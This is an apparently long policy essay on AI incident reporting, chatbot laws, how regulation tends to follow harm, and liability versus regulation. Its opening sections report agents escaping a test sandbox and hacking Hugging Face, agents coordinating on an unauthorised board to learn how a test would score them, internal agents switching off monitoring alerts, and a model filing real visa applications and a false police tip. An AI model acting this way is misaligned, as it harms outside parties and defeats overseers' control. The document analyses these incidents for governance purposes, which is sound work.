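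Reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, which may be long after it happened. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the incident in late September and the police learned of it in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew. A shorter legal deadline would therefore have made little difference, though better monitoring by the company could have shortened the delay.

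Sometimes a company knows about a failure but is slow to report it. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but their definitions of a reportable incident are essentially the same as California's. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met those definitions so far.

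### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental models when its agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The agents were not running in a product that the public was using. About 700 of them attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

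OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, later published a technical report, and let METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face believed that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them. This difference matters to anyone designing the next evaluation, and Hugging Face could not have found it in its own records. But the investigation was voluntary, and *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the investigation's limited scope left important questions open.

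California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception trigger could plausibly have applied. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law and "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

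OpenAI notified the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition arguably leaves out a hack that causes none of the listed harms. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. OpenAI filed no formal report when another incident, known as RubyGems, came to light, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

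A report does not guarantee a thorough investigation either. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had sent about their agents' break-ins insufficient and requested more information. The office had gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

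California found out more through its ordinary legal powers than through SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

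The complaint also mentions that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This behavior resembles the deception that triggers reporting under SB 53. Reports under the law are exempt from public records requests, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI filed one unless the company or the state discloses it.

### A stress test of reporting criteria

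Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and then tried them on ten incidents. The criteria ask eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Is it so dangerous that authorities should hear of it before any harm appears, such as help with a biological weapon, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control?
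4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Would containing it take several countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault other systems may have?

Five incidents qualified for escalation, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. Two led to an alert. In one, researchers had found an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens for a platform used by AI agents. The remaining three did not meet the criteria. One was an allegation that OpenAI had failed to warn authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The AI might have helped someone prevent the attack but did not cause it, so the incident failed at the first question.

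Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged them, so the results are more a demonstration than a test. Two of the five escalations were close calls. Escalation normally required harm to reach level 4 on a five-level scale, and neither incident did so in any single category. The researchers escalated both by treating many small harms as one cluster, and they acknowledge that others might have judged differently. They did not apply the AI Act or SB 53 to the ten incidents. Their criticism of those laws is based on reading the texts, so it is easy to check.

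They identify four reasons why such laws miss incidents. One is that most reporting triggers apply only after harm is confirmed, even when a developer can see the danger but not its result. If a model helps somebody design a biological weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know what that person did next. Public health rules deal with this by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak.

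Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer would struggle to tell from its own data whether its system had breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's numerical thresholds are clear, but a data breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall well below them.

The other two problems are that the laws assess incidents one at a time and treat each one as having a beginning and an end.

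### Many small harms from one cause

The Grok image incident shows that a law that looks at each case separately can underrate the harm of the whole pattern. Thousands of people, acting independently, used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. The users intended the harm, so this was misuse and not an accident, but the scale came from a single feature that anyone could use. Gomez and colleagues would rate the severity of a typical image at level 2 or 3, and that of the whole pattern at level 4 or 5.

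The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to group technology incidents that share a root cause and assess them together. Its thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000. If each Grok image counted as one affected client, which is only a rough analogy, images produced at the peak rate would have crossed the client threshold within 15 hours. SB 53 has no such grouping rule, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident".

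Grouping works only if someone can identify the shared cause. A company can do this for its own product. But if several companies' models make the same mistake about a drug, each company may see only a few cases, and an authority would need reports from all of them to see the pattern.

An ongoing problem is harder still to report, because it has no start date from which to count 15 days. Some of ChatGPT's users are in distress every week, and some chatbot conversations make people's delusions worse. If any such harm triggered a report, the duty to report would never end and the reports would soon be useless, but if none did, the authority would never hear about the problem.

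Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerances*, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month and escalates only when losses exceed a set level. For AI, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI's category "signs of psychosis" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but aren't the same. They would then measure those harms continuously and report any abnormal change in how common, severe or unevenly spread they were.

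Suppose a regulator sets the baseline for the medicines assistant at one dangerous answer per million and requires a report if the rate rises by 20%. A faulty update that pushes the rate to 1.5 per million would trigger a report. But if use doubled and the rate stayed the same, twice as many people would get dangerous answers without triggering a report. A rate that was too high from the start would never trigger one either. The regulator would therefore also need limits on the rate itself and on the total number of failures, and would have to defend those numbers in public. Gomez and colleagues warn that if nobody sets common baselines, each developer will in effect choose its own.

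### Near misses and the federal steps of October 2026

If one failure in 1,000 injures someone, near misses provide about 1,000 times as many cases to study as injuries do. Aviation has learned from near misses for decades, and international rules require investigators to study them without assigning blame. In the United States, pilots and others can also report to NASA, which removes identifying details, rather than to the regulator that could punish them (TinyFish, *what the evidence list actually defines*). Gomez and colleagues found no binding rule requiring companies to report AI near misses.

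The US government moved closer to requiring companies to report AI incidents in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's real website. The model had been filling in a practice version of the form and switched to the real site when the practice version failed to load. The department did not process any of the applications. On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

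Later that month, the standards institute NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the document uses the term *control incident* when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the controls on it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. A *control near miss* creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The document recommends that companies keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart the system. These definitions suit rare failures much better than California's, but no company has to use them. The task force's demand sounds binding but has no stated penalty.

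GovAI's seven recommendations would make much of this mandatory:

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Most current triggers wait for harm |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face break-in happened in an evaluation |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could have refused to let METR in |
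| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | A victim may not know whose agent attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators can't study logs that no longer exist |
| Try out safe harbours, which limit the legal risk of reporting early and candidly | Companies fear that a report will become evidence against them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers may repeat the mistake |

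In one of the incidents in the stress test, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Rules on agent tracing would have helped in this case.

### Volume, legal exposure and security

A broad duty to report could send the authorities more reports than they could read. If the medicines assistant's developer had to report every dangerous answer separately, a thousand a day would produce 365,000 reports a year. Even if all 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit did nothing else, each would have to read about 10,000. A grouping rule like DORA's would combine most of these into one report about one fault, with a count of the dangerous answers. Because it reduces both over-reporting and under-reporting, it is one of the easier changes to defend. Authorities could also require reports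 of serious cases and make the rest voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, discusses this combination.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing it. California's complaint used what OpenAI had told investigators, and other developers will have noticed. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommended safe harbours to protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

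A safe harbour that is too wide would let a company escape responsibility for a harm by reporting it first. A narrower one could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other sources, and it could lapse if the company reported late or left out something important. Aviation's example only partly applies, because removing names from reports would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a few technical details could identify the one that reported.

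Details of how an agent escaped could also help attackers. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records, and officials must weigh trade secrets and security before passing them to other parts of government. Even then, the reports may contain redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). This secrecy protects the companies but can keep other developers from learning which safeguard failed. Those developers usually need to know the type of failure and the fix, not the exact steps of the escape, so an authority could send them a short technical summary soon after an incident. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

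California must produce its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and urges the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The summary will contain only anonymous totals for incidents that met the law's definition, so it could leave out the Hugging Face break-in.

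## Why regulation tends to follow harm

Governments often know about a danger for years but don't regulate it until people die. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars of regulation commonly say that new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Several causes could produce this pattern, and a remedy for one, such as better forecasting, may not address the others.

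### Causes of the delay

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Widely used software can still be changed quickly in some respects. OpenAI, for example, could replace a faulty version of ChatGPT for everyone in about a day, but users' habits and companies' revenue are harder to change. Collingridge recommended introducing technologies in small steps and keeping them easy to correct, since he didn't expect better prediction to solve the problem. Staged release and rollback are based on the same reasoning.

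Even if everyone foresaw a harm, the law would often be late because legislatures are slow. California legislators introduced SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later, which is quick for a legislature. During that year, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, withdrew it, and replaced its default model with GPT-5. "The pace of technology is moving faster than government can put guardrails in," the California legislator Josh Lowenthal said in the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

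The costs of a rule also fall on companies that can organise against it, while the benefits are spread among people who can't easily organise to support it. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 million a year each and prevent 50 serious injuries a year among 100 million users. If preventing an injury is worth $5 million, the rule would provide $250 million in benefits a year at a cost of $100 million. But each company would save $20 million a year by blocking the rule, which gives it a strong reason to lobby, while the average user would gain only $2.50 a year from it. The 50 people the rule would protect each year don't know that they would otherwise be injured. After a disaster, the victims are known, and their families can testify.

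A disaster also draws attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such an event a *focusing event*. It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests that worse could follow, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. A disaster also leads to new evidence, because investigators and courts can demand documents that nobody outside the company involved had seen.

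A standing condition has no such moment, so legislators may notice it only through one striking case and then write rules that fit the case better than the condition. Among the 185 accounts of mental health harms that people linked to chatbots, delusions were far more common than deaths by suicide. Yet *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve state laws on companion chatbots require a response to suicidal thoughts, while only some cover other crises. Legislators could reasonably reply that suicide is the gravest of these harms.

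Finally, agencies need staff and powers before they can enforce anything. California's SB 1119, a stricter chatbot law, was signed in September 2026. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of an earlier version, projects significant one-time costs and major annual costs for the attorney general. The June version gave the attorney general until January 2028 to write rules for outside audits, which would begin 180 days later. If the final law kept those dates, the first audits might not start until mid-2028.

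### Two disasters in US drug law

In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture for safety. The medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Companies didn't need government approval to sell a new drug at the time, and the FDA could seize this one only because it was called an "elixir" but didn't contain alcohol, as an elixir was supposed to.

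President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, less than a year after the deaths. It required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Officials had started drafting the bill in March 1933, four and a half years before the deaths, so the disaster alone does not explain the law.

In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, one of the drafters, describes the five-year campaign for the bill. Nearly every member of Congress had a business in their district that the bill would affect. Newspapers, which depended on advertising for medicines, hardly mentioned it. The New York Times put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to ask the FDA what had become of the bill.

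Cavers nevertheless saw "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". The industries aimed to make that law as narrow as possible. Cavers was writing after it passed, when it may have seemed more inevitable than it had in 1936. USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* describes the bill as deadlocked until the deaths, and the FDA's *Part II*, a history of the period, credits the public outcry with pushing it through Congress. The disaster probably determined when the law passed.

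The deaths had a clearer effect on the law's content. The drafters had kept to the FDA's existing role of catching violations after they happened. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better if it were feasible, but he also thought that Congress would not have accepted one and that the science might not be ready. After the deaths, Congress accepted a requirement to prove safety before sale, which was a large step toward licensing.

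Thalidomide had a less direct effect on the law. A German company introduced it as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, until it was banned in November 1961. By then it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the market in the United States. News of her role built support for a stronger law, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative*. The disaster moved Congress to act even though the existing American system had largely prevented it in the United States.

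In this case, too, a bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had proposed it mainly to lower drug prices, but it lacked support. *Orphans in the Market* explains that after thalidomide, Congress passed a heavily revised version in October 1962 that emphasised safety and efficacy and dropped most of the provisions on price competition.

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bill before the disaster | Stricter rules on food, drugs and false claims, with new controls on cosmetics | More government control of the drug industry, and lower prices |
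| What the disaster probably changed | The timing, and the need to prove safety before sale | The subject of the bill, and whether it passed at all |
| Time from the disaster to the law | About 8 months | About 11 months after the ban |

The 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which did not address the thalidomide disaster very well, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and against nausea. A more relevant provision put the FDA in charge of overseeing trials; companies had previously been free to send unapproved drugs to qualified researchers. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* dismisses both the 1938 and 1962 drug laws as "knee-jerk legislation" that relied too much on animal tests, and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice. That criticism of the tests may be fair, but "knee-jerk"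 seems the wrong word for the 1938 law, which took five years to pass.

### Chatbots: from the first deaths to the first duties

The chatbot laws also drew on both older drafts and new tragedies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists several deaths in which families or officials allege that a chatbot played a part. A death that followed conversations with a chatbot might have happened anyway.

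| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports a man's death by suicide, which his widow links to conversations with a chatbot |
| November 2023 | A 13-year-old in Colorado dies by suicide after months of using Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters; the family's lawsuit follows in September 2025 |
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old who used Character.AI dies by suicide; the family sues in October |
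| January 2025 | California legislators introduce SB 243 |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who used ChatGPT, dies by suicide |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls and alerts to parents |
| October 2025 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs SB 243 and vetoes a stricter bill; Character.AI announces a ban on users under 18 |
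| November 2025 | New York's companion-chatbot law takes effect |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google settle lawsuits |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Twelve states have companion-chatbot laws; Newsom signs SB 1119 |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. OpenAI has denied that it caused his death. Other families are also suing the company in a San Francisco court, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (December 2026).

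The delay between harm and law depends on which event one counts from. The first duty to take effect in the United States was New York's, in November 2025, about a year after the first high-profile American lawsuit, 20 months after the death that led to it, and 31 months after the Belgian report. California's duties took effect two months after New York's.

The companies moved faster. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after Raine's parents sued. Character.AI announced its ban on minors about a year after its first such lawsuit and about a week before New York's law took effect. The ban took full effect a few weeks after the law did. But a company can reverse such a change at any time, and its competitors don't have to copy it.

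In February 2024, well before any of these American deaths became widely known, California legislators said they didn't want to wait too long, as they had with social media and online privacy (Myrow (2024)). They introduced SB 243 three months before Raine died, so his death can't have caused it. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that the bill gained attention afterwards, but Governing reported that it had narrowed considerably from its first draft and lost supporters. After Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 (Nguyễn (2025), in *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI*), the head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media called it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

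SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. The bill that Newsom vetoed the day he signed SB 243 would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm.

Raine's death had a clearer effect on SB 1119, which is named after him. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and exposes companies to liability. Operators must also assess the risks before releasing a chatbot. In the June version, the limits were one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed them, and most duties started on 1 July 2027. If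 the final law kept that date, those duties will begin 22 months after Raine's parents sued.

### The twelve state laws and the lawsuits

By 1 September 2026, companion-chatbot laws were in force in New York, California and Hawaii. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve states require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, as Tobey and colleagues explain, and ten add protections for minors. Connecticut's unusually strict law bans offering a companion chatbot to minors if the chatbot could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, a ban much like the one in the bill Newsom vetoed.

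In Washington State, the push for a law came after families had sued OpenAI, according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). Congress had the same information but had passed nothing by June 2026. In April, a Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. But the full Senate had not scheduled a vote, according to Tulfo and Liu's *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (2026).

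States could also use existing laws. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent AI companies a non-binding letter asking for safety tests before release and procedures for recalling chatbots whose dangerous answers the companies could not stop. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI.

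The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and cite the behaviour of its agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Five of the eight states had not passed a companion-chatbot law, and the laws in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska do not take effect until 2027. A general ban on deceiving consumers was available from the day ChatGPT went on sale, but attorneys general used it against OpenAI only after several families had investigated.

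### Industry's part in writing the rules

Once a death makes some law likely, a company gains more from shaping the bill that passes than from opposing every bill. Cavers described the same calculation in the 1930s. In December 2025, OpenAI proposed a California ballot measure that closely followed SB 243, which was already law. Redwood City Pulse (2026) reports that critics saw the proposal as an attempt to block stronger rules. Common Sense Media was planning a stricter measure, and both texts said that the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail, according to CalMatters.

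OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals in January 2026. Other child-safety advocates objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI alone (LAist), and the two organisations later halted the measure. But according to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 1119 built on the measure's framework, so OpenAI helped to shape a law that now binds it. The company backed the final bill, saying it preserved teenagers' access to useful tools (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*).

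SB 1119 contains duties that SB 243 lacked, and a coalition of trade associations opposed the June version as too burdensome, so OpenAI's support does not prove that the law is weak. A network representing startups complained that the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies, which may help explain why OpenAI, a large company, could accept them.

The evidence from other states is more worrying. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026 and found them strikingly similar to an Oregon law, but with new limits on companies' liability. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could have covered popular products from Google and Meta. The most restrictive bill left enforcement entirely to the attorney general, who may not have the staff for it. Google publicly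 supported three of the bills and suggested changes to Hawaii's text. Transformer could not establish who wrote the exemptions, and Google did not answer its questions about them. In September, McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

A trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI gave another reason for limiting the duties. It argued that if companies had to identify minors, they would need to check every user's age or collect more data about users. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify exempting chatbots built into other products. Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business use or other narrow functions, which suggests that its legislators resisted at least some of the pressure.

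### Rules that came before a disaster

Some rules are written before any harm is known to have occurred. In 1974, scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease, though none was known to have done so. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in June 1976. It began relaxing them two years later, as no evidence of danger had appeared.

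Most of the usual causes of delay were missing. The people who would have to follow the rules had asked for them. Only a modest number of laboratories did this work, and NIH needed no new powers because it could withhold their funding. The guidelines didn't bind private companies that took no NIH money, so the case offers little guidance on how to regulate a large industry that opposes the rules.

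California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026, although no AI catastrophe of the size it describes had occurred. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Without such a catastrophe, it was easier to enact a law requiring companies to disclose information than one requiring a level of safety.

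The EU AI Act is a less clear counterexample. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed but after AI had done harm. Three months earlier, the Dutch government had resigned because the tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud. EU legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which drew attention as a focusing event does, although it was not a disaster.

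Passing a law early did not bring all of its duties into force early:

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, though models released before then have until August 2027 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | In force |
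| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | August 2026 | In force |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. The main reason was that the technical standards for compliance weren't ready. Some countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and companies had lobbied for a delay. As a result, the high-risk rules for hiring tools will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

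The same agreement added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, after an outcry over the Grok images. This rule followed harm, although the law was largely written in advance.

### Which cases people remember

Everyone who studies drug regulation knows about the 1937 elixir. Few people remember disasters that led to no law, or dull laws that no disaster preceded. A list of famous cases will therefore make the link between disasters and laws look stronger than it is. Suppose legislators could have regulated 1,000 hazards over 20 years, with these invented results:

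| | New law | No new law |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 30 | 70 |
| No disaster | 60 | 840 |

Here, a disaster makes a law four and a half times as likely, raising the chance from 60 in 900 to 30 in 100. But two-thirds of the laws had no disaster before them, and most disasters produced no law. Someone who knew only the 30 famous cases would be roughly right about the first point but miss the other two.

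Coincidence adds to the problem. If disasters of some kind happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance that at least one falls in the year before any given law is

1 − e^(−r)

Even if disasters had no influence on laws and happened at random, 39% of laws would follow one within a year if disasters happened once every two years on average, and 95% would if there were three a year. By October 2026, one advocacy organisation and its partners had filed about 16 lawsuits against OpenAI, so almost any chatbot law would have come soon after a lawsuit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, though most bills fail.

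A better test starts with a full list of disasters and checks how a government responded to each. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg did this in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), using about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide from 1968 to 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or when other stories filled the news. The Olympics don't affect how badly victims need help, so this is strong evidence that attention itself changes what governments do. But companies rarely organise against disaster relief, and sending it is much easier than passing a law.

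Birkland's research, which is closer to regulation, compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including events that changed little. Earthquakes tended to produce more discussion of prevention than hurricanes, and he attributed this largely to a well-organised group of scientists and engineers who had proposals ready. The drug laws fit that explanation. Congress could act within a year of each disaster because somebody had already written a bill. A similar test for AI would have to list the hazards now, before anyone knows which of them will cause a disaster or lead to a law.

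## When to act before harm and when to wait

A rule that takes effect before anyone is hurt can save lives, but it can also target the wrong danger or hold back a useful system. The main alternative is liability, which lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) compared the two by asking whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

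### Shavell's four factors

Liability works well when companies understand a risk better than regulators do. But an AI developer may know little about its own rare failures, even though it has the model, the logs and the engineers, because it can't see the illnesses that follow a dangerous answer. A regulator that collected reports from hospitals and from every developer could know more than any one developer.

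The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because whatever it finds may help people who sue it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

Liability also deters less when the harm is larger than the company's assets. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so its owners face a loss of only $5 billion. The last two columns add the cost of the safety measures to the expected loss.

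| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected total for the developer | Expected total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under *strict liability*, the developer has to pay for harm however careful it was, and the basic measures are its cheapest choice. Ramakrishnan prefers *negligence*, under which a company that took reasonable care pays no damages, and thinks it would encourage both the advanced and the comprehensive measures. On these figures, negligence could encourage only the advanced measures. The developer would spend $50 million on them to escape liability, since the basic option costs it $60 million. It would not spend $200 million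 on the comprehensive measures to avoid a $60 million cost, so a regulator would have to require them directly.

Many injured people never sue. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 people fell ill but only 30 connected their illness to the assistant and told the company. Even if all 30 sued and won, the developer would pay for 3% of the harm. Courts could correct for this by multiplying each award by about 33, but they would first have to know that only 3% of the victims had sued.

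Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because courts get involved only after something goes wrong, while inspectors have to check products that never hurt anyone. That is a good reason to leave thousands of small AI products mainly to the courts, but a weaker one when thousands of products share a base model. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced base models, and inspecting them would cost far less than hearing a million claims after one fault affected every copy.

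For rare failures in widely used models, companies' limited ability to pay damages and their chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour regulation, while the other two factors are mixed. Shavell likewise concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators lack perfect information, so their rules will suit some companies badly, and liability is too weak to deter companies that expect to escape suit or go bankrupt. A rule can set a minimum level of safety, and liability can give the riskiest companies a reason to do more.

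### Release now, in stages or in a year

Suppose an assistant that checks prescriptions would prevent 400 deaths a year at full use. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, which at full use would kill 6,000 people before the company noticed and corrected it. A regulator has three options, and compares them over two years:

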